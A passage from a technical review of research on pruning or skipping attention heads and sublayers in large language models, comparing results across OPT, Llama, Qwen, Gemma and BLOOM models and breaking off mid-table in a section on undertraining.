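To find out how many components a single input needs, Liu and colleagues ran each input through the model twice. In the first run every head and neuron worked normally, and the researchers recorded which ones produced large outputs. In the second run they used only those. They measured the size of a head's output as the length of its vector:

$$\|A^h\|_2 = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \cdots + a_{128}^2}$$

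where $a_1$ to $a_{128}$ are the head's 128 output numbers at a token. If the length is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state, and replacing its output with zeros should make little difference.

Unlike the gradient score, this measure requires no correct answers or backward pass, but it doesn't account for how the output affects the model. In the earlier example, the head's output (2, −1) has size $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ whether deleting the head would help or harm the model. A head with a large output that is the same for every input also ranks high, even though a constant could replace it.

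Output size still works better than most simple alternatives. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of scoring heads on 14 Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models. A head's average output size, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best score for eight models and among the top three for 13. The amount of attention a head gives to the first token was the best score for only two.

With two runs per input, Liu and colleagues could switch off up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the feed-forward neurons for a given token. They tested OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters on tasks such as OpenBookQA and on Wikipedia text, and report similar predictions or performance in both runs. Up to 95% of the neurons can therefore be switched off for one token inside blocks that Bansal and colleagues could not remove whole.

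The 80% figure comes from an experiment that runs the model twice on each input. The first run uses the whole model to find which heads matter, so skipping the others in the second run saves no computation overall. To make the model faster, a program has to predict which heads will matter before computing them.

### Predicting which heads to use

For each layer, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a token's hidden state which heads would have large outputs. They used 500 samples of ordinary web text and left the language model's weights unchanged. The prediction for each layer uses the hidden state from the layer before, so it can run while the model is computing that earlier layer. This works because the hidden state changes little from one layer to the next. In OPT-175B, the cosine similarity between the states at neighbouring layers is around 0.99 from the second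 layer onwards, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

The trained predictor could skip about 50% of the heads without a clear loss, well short of the 80% in the two-run test. Its predictions were about 99% accurate in the early and late layers of OPT-175B but only about 93% in the middle ones. In OPT-66B, the heads that Bansal and colleagues found important were mostly in the middle layers, so errors there may be especially harmful.

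Liu and colleagues tested OPT-175B with half its heads and all its feed-forward neurons. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.82 to 10.87. Across seven tasks, accuracy fell most on RTE, by 1.1 points, or about three questions.

They then tested OPT-66B at 50% sparsity and BLOOM, an open multilingual model from the BigScience research project, with half of its heads and 70% of its neurons. The zero-shot scores, in per cent, were:

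| Task | OPT-66B, full | OPT-66B, reduced | BLOOM, full | BLOOM, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 87.0 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| LAMBADA | 75.1 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.6 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| PIQA | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| RTE | 60.3 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Winogrande | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

The average over these six tasks fell by 0.2 points in OPT-66B and 0.3 points in BLOOM. The table leaves out CB, which has too few questions to measure such small changes. The researchers skipped fewer neurons in BLOOM because its activation function, unlike ReLU, rarely produces exact zeros.

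Bansal and colleagues had already permanently deleted half of the heads in OPT-66B with hardly any change in average accuracy, so these results do not show that more of its heads are unnecessary. But Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads using labelled questions from each task, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their predictors on general text and used the same ones for all tasks. The BLOOM result extends per-input selection to another developer's model but does not show that any particular head in BLOOM is unnecessary.

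### Selection without context

Liu and colleagues also tried selecting components without using the surrounding text, and accuracy fell even at 50% sparsity. This seems to conflict with the finding that a fixed 70% of OPT-66B's heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy. If components must be chosen by context even at 50% sparsity, removing a fixed set of heads should reduce accuracy before reaching 70%.

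The context-free method chooses heads and neurons separately for each token instead of using a set chosen in advance. The researchers fed every layer the vector that the model assigns to a token before any layer has processed it, recorded which heads and neurons gave large outputs, and used only those in a second run. A word such as "bank" therefore gets the same components in a text about rivers as in one about money.

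This is a poor way to identify important heads in deep layers. Layer 40 normally receives a hidden state that contains the outputs of 39 earlier layers, so its response to an unprocessed token may barely resemble its normal behaviour. Bansal and colleagues measured every head on the hidden states it receives in normal use. They used questions from the same task with their correct answers, so their ranking contained information about the task that the context-free method lacked.

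The two results also differ in that Liu and colleagues restricted neurons as well as heads and looked for no loss of accuracy, while Bansal and colleagues accepted a fall of 4 to 7 points at 70%. The results are therefore compatible. The context-free experiment shows that one particular selection rule fails at 50%, much as ReCoRD's ranking failed on COPA and Winogrande at 70%, although other rankings worked better.

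### The same procedure on OPT and Llama

Models are hard to compare when their heads are selected by different methods, so Shrestha and colleagues used one procedure for five models from three generations. For each layer, they trained a small network, called a router, on 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to predict which heads would have the largest outputs. They kept all heads in the first layer, which had the highest importance score in a range of models, and used an equal number of heads in each of the later layers.

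They then lowered that number until average accuracy on nine zero-shot tasks began to fall. The tasks were MMLU and eight of the 14 from the original OPT-66B experiment. These are the results at the lowest share of heads that they considered safe:

| Model | Share in use after the first layer | Feed-forward neurons also skipped | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 50% of heads | yes | 53.1 → 52.4 | 0.7 |
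| OPT-66B | 30% of heads | yes | 57.0 → 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% of heads | no | 60.8 → 59.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% of heads | no | 64.7 → 63.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.5% of head groups | no | 72.4 → 71.3 | 1.0 |

The averages here are calculated from the individual task scores, and the losses are calculated from those averages before rounding. Shrestha and colleagues describe all the losses as within 1%, which is slightly too favourable.

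In OPT-66B, skipping 70% of the heads for each token lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while deleting 70% for each task had lowered it by 4 points on zero-shot prompts. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but per-input selection should do better because it can change heads between tokens. It also removes less of each head's computation, because Shrestha and colleagues still computed the keys and values of every head for every token. Unlike a deleted head, a head that the router skipped at one token could therefore still attend to that token when it was used later.

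The OPT models also ran with fewer feed-forward neurons, but this probably explains little of their loss of accuracy. The routers for OPT aimed to find 99% of the neurons that ReLU leaves above zero, and skipping neurons that ReLU sets to zero doesn't change the output. Llama's feed-forward blocks use a smoother function that produces few exact zeros, so the researchers left those blocks intact.

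### Larger OPT models need a smaller share

In a separate experiment, Shrestha and colleagues ranked heads by their actual output size rather than a router's prediction and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. With 30% of the heads active in each layer, perplexity rose by 5% in OPT-66B and by 37.4% in OPT-6.7B. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore fell by about 5% in the larger model and 27% in the smaller one.

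Accuracy shows the same trend. The lowest safe share of active heads was 50% in OPT-6.7B, 40% in OPT-30B and 30% in OPT-66B. These models have 32, 56 and 72 heads per layer, so about 16, 22 and 22 were active in each layer. The number of heads in use grew much less than the number available, so a high percentage of skipped heads in a large model may partly reflect how many heads its designers gave it.

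The trend may not extend beyond OPT. Llama 2 7B and 13B both needed 50% of their heads, and Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the comparison, needed the highest share. The Llama models trained on far more text than OPT did, which may have left fewer heads unused.

### Heads that share keys and values

The 62.5% for Llama 3.1 70B is hard to compare with the other shares because it counts groups of heads. This model uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer has 64 heads in eight groups of eight. Shrestha and colleagues switched whole groups on or off, so 62.5% means five groups, or 40 heads, in each layer.

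A group has to stay on if even one of its heads is necessary. Suppose that a token needs only 30% of the heads and that these are scattered at random over the groups. The probability that a group of eight contains none of them is

$$0.7^8 \approx 0.06$$

so the token would need about 94% of the groups. A model with exactly as many idle heads as OPT-66B could therefore appear to have almost none. The actual figure of 62.5% suggests that the necessary heads cluster in certain groups, that the model can tolerate the loss of some useful heads, or both. It does not show that Llama 3.1 70B needs twice as many heads as OPT-66B.

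Shrestha and colleagues also point out that heads with shared keys and values are less varied. This could make individual heads easier to replace, but selecting whole groups cannot test that. *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) describes a design that selects individual heads within each group for each token. However, the model is trained this way from the start, so the results cannot show how many heads an ordinarily trained Llama model could skip.

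### The tasks that suffered most

In the Llama 2 models, almost all of the loss came from two of the nine tasks, MMLU and RTE. Accuracy on MMLU fell by the 6.2 and 4.8 points mentioned earlier. Accuracy on RTE fell from 62.8% to 55.2% in Llama 2 7B and from 65.3% to 57.8% in Llama 2 13B.

Llama 2 7B lost a total of 13.8 points on RTE and MMLU but gained a total of 1.4 on the other seven tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model lost 12.9 points across all nine tasks, 12.3 of them on RTE and MMLU. Although the average loss was 1.4 points, the losses were therefore large on the two tasks that Shrestha and colleagues describe as challenging. Even with five solved examples in the prompt, using half of the heads reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on MMLU from 45.8% to 38.1%.

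The pattern was different in Llama 3.1 70B, where RTE improved by 3.2 points and every other task got worse, by an average of 1.6 points. The largest drops were on OpenBookQA (3 points) and MMLU (2.1 points).

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models can skip a smaller share of their heads when the test is demanding. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the outputs of low-scoring heads to zero, choosing the heads anew for each input, and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Across their 14 models, they could remove an average of about 12% of heads on MMLU with five solved examples, 14% on Winogrande and 21% on PIQA. With the best scoring method for each model, the share on MMLU ranged from 6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 21% in a version of OLMo 2 7B.

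These shares are much lower than the 50% that Llama 2 models could skip, but they were measured by a different standard. Llama 2 7B lost far more than 1% on MMLU when Shrestha and colleagues switched off half of its heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also aimed to remove at most 30% of heads, so they could not have found a share like OPT-66B's 70%. But they picked the best of several scores for each model using the same questions they used to measure accuracy, which makes the shares somewhat too high.

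Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDE*, tested larger cuts in Llama 3 models and Qwen3-14B. They trained routers to keep the model's predictions accurate instead of imitating a ranking by output size. For each token, the routers switched off groups of heads that share keys and values, and small groups of feed-forward neurons. The target, 25% or 50%, was the average of the shares skipped in the two parts. With the model's own weights frozen and feed-forward groups of 32 neurons, average accuracy in per cent was:

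| Model | Tests | Full model | 25% skipped | 50% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 tasks with given answers | 71.6 | 70.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 tasks with given answers | 73.6 | 72.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 tasks with written answers | 84.8 | 78.0 | 71.5 |

The tasks with written answers were mathematical word problems, programming, and following detailed instructions. At the 50% target, Qwen3-14B lost 13.3 points on these tasks and 4.6 points on those where it only rated given answers. Tests like those used on OPT-66B can therefore miss much of the damage. Further training with small additional weight matrices raised the score on written answers from 71.5% to 73.1%, recovering part of the loss.

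These losses come from skipping heads and neurons together, so they do not show how many heads could be skipped on their own. With the 50% target, the routers in Llama 3.1 8B skipped 63% of the head groups and 31% of the neuron groups. When Hu and colleagues required the routers to skip roughly equal shares of each, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 58.0%.

The skew towards skipping attention was strongest when the total cut was small. In Llama 3.2 3B, at a target of 10%, the share of attention skipped was 5.9 times the share of feed-forward neurons skipped (about 17% against 3%). At a target of 70%, the ratio was 1.3. This resembles the result for OPT-66B, which could lose a much larger share of its heads than of its feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward units here were small groups of neurons instead of whole blocks. But the target favoured cuts to attention, because it counted both parts equally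 although the feed-forward part contains far more of the model's weights.

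## Removing the same heads for every input in other model families

Bansal and colleagues ranked OPT-66B's heads separately for each task and deleted the lowest-ranked ones anywhere in the model. None of the later studies described below repeats this experiment on another model of similar size. In the tests closest in size, researchers used Llama models with 70 billion parameters but deleted all the heads in a layer together. Others deleted individual heads from much smaller Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and published detailed scores only for cuts of up to a quarter of the heads. Bansal and colleagues had also proposed testing instruction-tuned models, but the tests on those are even less complete.

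In most of these models, a sizeable share of the heads contributes little to multiple-choice accuracy. But removing about 70% of the heads hurts all of them more than it hurt OPT-66B, and the losses are often much larger when a model has to write out its answer.

### Deleting sink heads from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, deleted sink heads, which put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little to the output. The first token is a marker for the beginning of the text and has no content of its own. The score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the average attention that it gives to this token:

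$$S^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{t,0}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha_{t,0}$ is the attention from position $t$ to the first token. A head that gives the first token 100%, 90%, 80% and 90% of its attention at four positions scores 0.9.

The researchers computed each head's sink score on MMLU questions and removed the heads with the highest scores. They set each removed head's slice of the output matrix to zero, which has the same effect as the zero ablation used on OPT-66B. They removed the same heads for every task and did not retrain the model afterwards. Unlike the gradient score, the sink score can be computed without correct answers.

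Sok and colleagues report a "pruning ratio" of 0.125 or 0.25 without saying whether it counts heads or weights. The overlaps they publish between the sets of heads chosen by different methods suggest that it counts heads. If it does, a ratio of 0.125 means removing one head per layer in Gemma-3-4B, which had 32 layers of 8 heads each that could be pruned, since they left the first and last layers alone. Two methods would pick either the same head in a layer or different ones, so their average overlap would be a multiple of 1/32. The three published overlaps are 0.2188, 0.1250 and 0.3438, or 7/32, 4/32 and 11/32. The overlaps for Gemma-3-4B at 0.25 and for Gemma-3-12B at 0.125 are also consistent with counting heads.

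The ratio is therefore almost certainly the fraction of heads removed from each layer except the first and last. A ratio of 0.125 removes about 12% of all heads in the model, and 0.25 removes about 24%. The 70% for OPT-66B is also a share of all heads.

The researchers measured average accuracy (in per cent) on eight multiple-choice tasks, which were MMLU and seven of the 14 tasks from the OPT-66B study. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

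| Model | Accuracy, all heads | 12% removed | 24% removed | Perplexity at the same three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 10.2, 11.3, 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6 | – | 69.4 | 10.2, –, 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 66.9 | 63.1 | 7.7, 11.2, 20.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 17.3, 19.9, 34.9 |

With 12% of the heads removed, no average in the table fell by more than 0.7 points. With 24% removed, the averages fell by 2.2 to 4.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.9 points on MMLU, from 65.3% to 52.4%, and an average of 2.9 points on the seven tasks also used in the OPT-66B study. OPT-66B lost at most about 1 point on average with half of its heads removed.

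Part of this contrast comes from the methods. Sok and colleagues used one ranking for everything and removed the same number of heads from each layer, whereas Bansal and colleagues did neither. The OPT-66B average also includes tasks with near-chance accuracy, which can hide a loss.

The choice of ranking makes a large difference even within one model. With 24% of its heads removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept an average of 63.1% when heads were ranked by the sink score, 57.2% when they were ranked by the size of the weights combined with the size of their inputs, and 40.3% when they were ranked by the weights alone. The sink score may also fall well short of the best possible ranking, so 24% may not be the limit for Llama-3.1-8B.

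Removing heads raised perplexity before it lowered accuracy much. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 12% of the heads raised perplexity by 46% but lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. Which method is better can also depend on the measure. When 24% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B were removed, choosing them with the score that uses both weights and inputs gave a perplexity of 10.8, about half that from choosing them by sink score, but lower accuracy.

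### Written answers and long texts

Sok and colleagues also tested models that had lost 12% of their heads on tasks where they had to produce the answer themselves. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, HumanEval requires short computer programs, and TriviaQA asks trivia questions. The scores before and after the cut, in per cent, were:

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
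|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5 → 66.7 | 42.7 → 40.2 | 74.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 |

Qwen3-4B lost 54.4 points on GSM8K and 20.7 on HumanEval, although its multiple-choice average fell by only 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B also had to write its solutions step by step but lost only 4.6 points, so the small errors that can accumulate over a long solution do not explain the difference between the two models.

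Bansal and colleagues did not test written answers, so a similar loss in OPT-66B could have gone unnoticed.

On long documents, the clearest losses came in summarising government reports. The score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 27.0 to 14.0 in Gemma-3-4B, from 30.2 to 23.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.0 to 23.5 in Qwen3-4B. On two question-answering tests, HotpotQA and QASPER, the intact models scored only 7 to 13 out of 100, so scores had little room to fall. The largest drop on either test was 4.4 points, for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA. Llama-3.1-8B's score on QASPER did not fall.

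### Removing attention from the upper layers

Important heads in OPT-66B are mostly in the intermediate layers, which suggests cutting elsewhere. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, did this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They call the method HARP. It removes the query and key matrices of every head in a number of upper layers and keeps the value and output matrices. Without queries and keys, a head cannot compare tokens, so each position receives only its own value. The attention step in such a layer becomes

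$$\mathbf{H} \leftarrow \mathbf{H} + \alpha\,\mathbf{H}\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{W}_O$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ holds the hidden states. The factor $\alpha$ compensates for the change in the size of the output when the head no longer averages over many tokens. Starting from the top layer, Liu and Liu tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that gave the lowest perplexity.

With $\alpha = 0$, the layer's heads contribute nothing, as in zero ablation. With any other value they still process the current token but take no information from earlier ones. HARP is therefore a milder change than deleting the heads outright. Even so, it lowered scores considerably on five tasks with written answers, which included GSM8K, trivia questions and a set of difficult reasoning problems:

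| Model | Share of heads affected | GSM8K | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 49.7 → 36.2 | 43.1 → 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1/4 | 36.5 → 23.9 | 39.1 → 32.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 78.3 → 62.2 | 49.3 → 38.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1/7 | 68.3 → 30.0 | 51.2 → 36.6 |

Liu and Liu compared HARP, which cuts in the upper layers, with four methods that remove the same share of heads from a wider range of layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, these four methods had average scores between 12.6% and 20.6%, with GSM8K scores below 3%. HARP was much less harmful. However, the other methods also delete the value and output parts of a head, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which layers are cut.

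Whether the upper layers need attention depends on the task. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) skipped attention from a chosen layer to the top in 32-layer models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Three models named the capitals of countries about as well as usual if the skipping began after layer 20 to 25. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, Llama 2 7B stayed about as accurate as usual only if the skipping began at about layer 27 or later, and Mistral 7B lost accuracy wherever it began.

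The fourth model, Llemma-7B, is specialised in mathematics. The researchers gave it sums of single digits such as "1+2+3=", and skipping attention reduced its accuracy to chance in all cases. They suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to keep attending to all of them through its upper layers. None of the 14 tasks used on OPT-66B consists of arithmetic, though Bansal and colleagues also tested their pooled ranking on MathQA.

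### Translation learned from the prompt

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, studied translation in GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B. They fitted gates to the models' heads with a penalty on the number of heads left on, as Voita and colleagues had done in 2019. For translation between English and French, the gates switched off around 10% of the heads. Voita and colleagues, by contrast, had removed most of the encoder heads from a model trained only to translate.

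The researchers conclude that general language models have no small set of specialised translation heads. The 10% figure is weak evidence for this, because a stronger penalty would have switched off more heads. The main text also gives no translation scores for the models with gates, so it doesn't show how switching off heads affects translation quality.

Other experiments in the same paper show more clearly what the heads do. The researchers blocked attention to the instructions and solved examples from a given layer upwards. In Llama 7B, translation into English was almost unaffected if the block began at layer 14 of 32, while translation into French needed the examples until about layer 18. But when the researchers blocked attention to the whole input, including the sentence to be translated, Llama 7B and GPT-Neo never matched their normal quality, however late the block began. The upper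 layers therefore still used the source sentence but no longer used the examples.

Switching off all attention heads in one middle layer made GPT-Neo's translations much worse, while switching them off in a late layer usually had little effect. The damage was greatest in roughly the layers where the model used the prompt to identify the task as translation.

### Deleting whole attention sublayers

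An attention sublayer consists of all the heads in one layer. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that removing a third of the attention sublayers from Llama 2 13B lowered its average score on a standard collection of tests from 58.5% to 56.8%. The paper's abstract gives the loss as 1.8%, but the abstract of the workshop version gives 0.9%. Removing a third of the feed-forward sublayers instead lowered the average to 48.2%.

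He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, tested models close to OPT-66B in size. They scored each sublayer by how much it changes the direction of the hidden state. If $X$ is the state before the sublayer and $Y$ the state after it has added its output, the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{X \cdot Y}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}$$

Suppose the state is (10, 0) and the sublayer adds (0, 1). The direction hardly changes, and the score is 0.005. If the sublayer adds (0, 5) instead, the score is 0.11. He and colleagues computed the scores once on ordinary text and deleted the lowest-scoring sublayers in a single step, without retraining. The same sublayers were therefore missing for every task.

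Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, applied the same deletion method to Llama 3.1 70B, storing its weights in 4 bits each so that it fitted on one processor. They also tried replacing the sublayers instead of deleting them. Each of these models has 80 attention sublayers with 64 heads. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| Sublayers removed | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B with replacements |
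|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 32 (40%) | 73.8 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| 40 (50%) | 71.5 | 73.3 | – | – |
| 48 (60%) | 66.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| 54 (67.5%) | – | – | 48.3 | 65.4 |

The averages cover eight tasks for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 but only four for Llama 3, so the columns are not directly comparable.

Removing 40% of the heads from each of the three models barely changed multiple-choice accuracy. This result is in some respects stronger than the one for OPT-66B, because a single pruned version of each model performed all the tasks and the researchers chose which heads to remove without using labelled questions. It is good evidence that models other than OPT also have heads that are redundant across inputs.

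At larger cuts, the Llama models lost more accuracy than OPT-66B. With 60% of the heads removed, their average accuracy fell by 4.1 to 7.0 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for OPT-66B. With 67.5% removed, Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 points. Guessing would score about 34% on its eight tasks, so this was two thirds of its margin over guessing. OPT-66B lost between a fifth and a third of its margin with 70% removed.

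These larger losses do not prove that Llama needs more of its heads than OPT does, because deleting a sublayer removes its useful heads along with the useless ones.

In the Llama 3 family, deleting half of the attention sublayers lowered performance on four tasks by 1.8 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 12.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), the journal version of He and colleagues' paper, uses the larger model's result as its leading example. However, when Shrestha and colleagues selected heads for each input, their largest Llama model needed the highest share of its heads. The relation between size and redundancy thus depends on how researchers measure redundancy.

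### Whole sublayers compared with scattered heads

In one comparison, deleting whole attention sublayers did less damage than deleting single heads, although it is a cruder method. Erdogan and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 attention sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B, which contain 256 heads. Average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 70.2% to 69.8%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 65.0%. Sok and colleagues removed about 240 heads from the same model, spread evenly over 30 layers, and average accuracy on the same eight tasks fell by 4.2 points. The test prompts differed somewhat, but probably not enough to explain this gap.

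This is likely because the dispensable heads cluster in certain layers. A rule that removes eight heads from every layer would then delete useful heads in some layers and leave dispensable ones in others. Sok and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate how many heads Llama-3.1-8B can lose.

Removing heads in clusters does not always preserve accuracy. In a separate test, Sok and colleagues deleted 23 of the 34 attention sublayers of Gemma-3-4B, or 68% of its heads. Average accuracy fell from 64.8% to 33.1%, about the level of guessing, and perplexity rose from 10 to 2.5 million. Deleting four complete layers, including their attention and feed-forward parts, removed about as many weights but lowered average accuracy only to 58.9%.

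Removing whole layers still lowered performance substantially. When Sok and colleagues deleted about a quarter of them, the average fell from 71.6% to 54.7% in Gemma-3-12B and from 67.3% to 39.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. The simpler method of deleting later layers first gave a higher average in the Llama model, 42.6%. With about an eighth of the layers removed, Qwen3-4B fell from 64.9% to 57.0%. Removing an eighth of the layers did less damage in larger Gemma models. It multiplied perplexity by 1.96 in the 4-billion-parameter model, 1.70 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.61 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

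### Feed-forward sublayers and the number of weights

He and colleagues also deleted feed-forward sublayers from Llama 2 70B. Removing 16 of the 80 lowered its average score from 73.9% to 65.9%, while removing 16 attention sublayers lowered it by only 0.1 points. As in OPT-66B, a much larger share of the attention than of the feed-forward sublayers could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

The difference between cutting attention and cutting feed-forward sublayers shrinks again when cuts are measured by the number of weights removed. Each layer of Llama 2 70B has about 151 million weights in its attention sublayer and 705 million in its feed-forward sublayer. Deleting 32 attention sublayers removes 4.8 billion weights and loses 0.1 points, clearly the smallest loss. But deleting 40 removes 6.0 billion weights and loses 2.4 points, while deleting 8 feed-forward sublayers removes 5.6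 billion and loses 1.4. Once the easiest attention sublayers to remove are gone, cutting attention no longer loses fewer points per weight than cutting feed-forward sublayers.

### Replacing attention with a linear function

Erdogan and colleagues' replacement for an attention sublayer is a linear function of the current token's state:

$$\hat{Y} = WX + b, \qquad W = C_{YX}C_{XX}^{-1}, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[Y] - W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

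Here $X$ is the sublayer's input at one token and $Y$ is the attention output there. $C_{XX}$ describes how the input numbers vary together, and $C_{YX}$ describes how the output varies with the input. These choices of $W$ and $b$ give the smallest average squared error of any linear function. The researchers calculated them from 256 samples of web text, without training by gradient descent. If $W$ were zero, the replacement would be the average output, as in mean ablation.

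The function uses no information from other tokens, which is what attention heads provide. Yet Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.4% with 54 sublayers replaced and 48.3% with 54 deleted, so replacement avoided 17.1 of the 27.7 points lost through deletion. On MMLU, the scores were 65.3% and 36.6%.

Much of the damage from deleting attention therefore came from losing outputs that were predictable from the current token alone. Zero ablation treats all of this damage as evidence that the head is needed, so the 70% figure for OPT-66B might have been higher with replacements of this kind. Replacing heads would save fewer weights than deleting them, since each replacement in Llama 3.1 70B has about 67 million weights, nearly half as many as the attention sublayer it replaces.

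### Instruction-tuned models

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, tested three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 math problems. They zeroed one head at a time in four layers. Deleting a head often left accuracy unchanged or raised it, but deleting one particular head in the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

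In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers compared many heads on few questions, and the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck. Removing heads one at a time also doesn't show how many the model could lose at once.

Two other comparisons suggest that later training does not greatly change which attention a model needs. Sia and colleagues found that Llama 7B and its chat version stopped needing the examples in a translation prompt at about the same layer. Erdogan and colleagues deleted half of the attention sublayers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained further on reasoning. It lost 13.4 points, compared with 15.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, they tested the reasoning model only on multiple-choice questions, not on the long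 written solutions it was trained to produce.

### The results side by side

Losses in the table are in percentage points of average accuracy unless otherwise noted. Only the first study fitted its choice of what to remove separately to each of several tasks, as was done for OPT-66B.

| Study | Model | Removed | Result | Further obstacles to comparison with OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B | 70% of heads | Loss of 4 to 7 | – |
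| Sok and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 12% of heads | Loss of 0.6, but 54.4 on GSM8K | Small model, equal number of heads per layer |
| Sok and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 23% of heads | Loss of 4.2, including 12.9 on MMLU | Small model, equal number of heads per layer |
| Sok and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 68% of heads | Loss of 31.7, to the level of guessing | Small model, whole sublayers |
| Liu and Liu | Four models, 7–9 billion parameters | Queries and keys of 1/7 or 1/4 of heads | Loss of 7.1 to 14.6 | Small models, values kept, written answers |
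| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Four models, 6–7 billion parameters | All attention above a chosen layer | Little loss on capitals, chance level on sums | Small models, whole sublayers |
| Sia and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLOOM 3B | About 10% of heads | No translation score in the main text | Small models, learned gates, written translations |
| *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* | Llama 2 13B | A third of attention sublayers | Loss of 1.7 | Smaller model, whole sublayers |
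| He and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 50% or 60% of attention sublayers | Loss of 2.4 or 7.0 | Whole sublayers |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 50% or 60% of attention sublayers | Loss of 1.8 or 4.1 | Whole sublayers, only four tasks |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 67.5% of attention sublayers | Loss of 27.7, or 10.6 with replacements | Whole sublayers, 4-bit weights |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four instruction-tuned models, 1.5–8 billion parameters | One head at a time | Often no loss, but near-zero accuracy without one early head | Small models, single deletions, written solutions |

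## Why so many heads could be removed

Bansal and colleagues took their result as a sign that OPT-66B had too little training. Later work supports three other explanations, and all four could be partly true. Many heads may be inactive on most inputs, other components may compensate for the removed heads, and the 14 tasks may need only a few heads.

### Too little training

Bansal and colleagues wrote that large language models "may be under-trained". The Amazon Science article says more firmly that OPT-66B "and quite likely other prominent LLMs" are undertrained. Every head starts with random weights and gradually acquires a function. If training stops early, many heads may still do little, so removing them would barely reduce accuracy. A model of a given size should then have fewer removable heads the longer it trains.

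The usual yardstick comes from the 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, which Bansal and colleagues cite. It found that a fixed amount of computing power gives the lowest loss at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues collected about 180 billion tokens of text for OPT and planned the training schedule for 300 billion, so the models would read some of the text more than once. Llama 2 had 2 trillion tokens, according to *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), a paper on pruning it, and Meta reports about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. The last column shows the lowest share of heads per input that Shrestha and colleagues considered safe:

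| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of heads needed |
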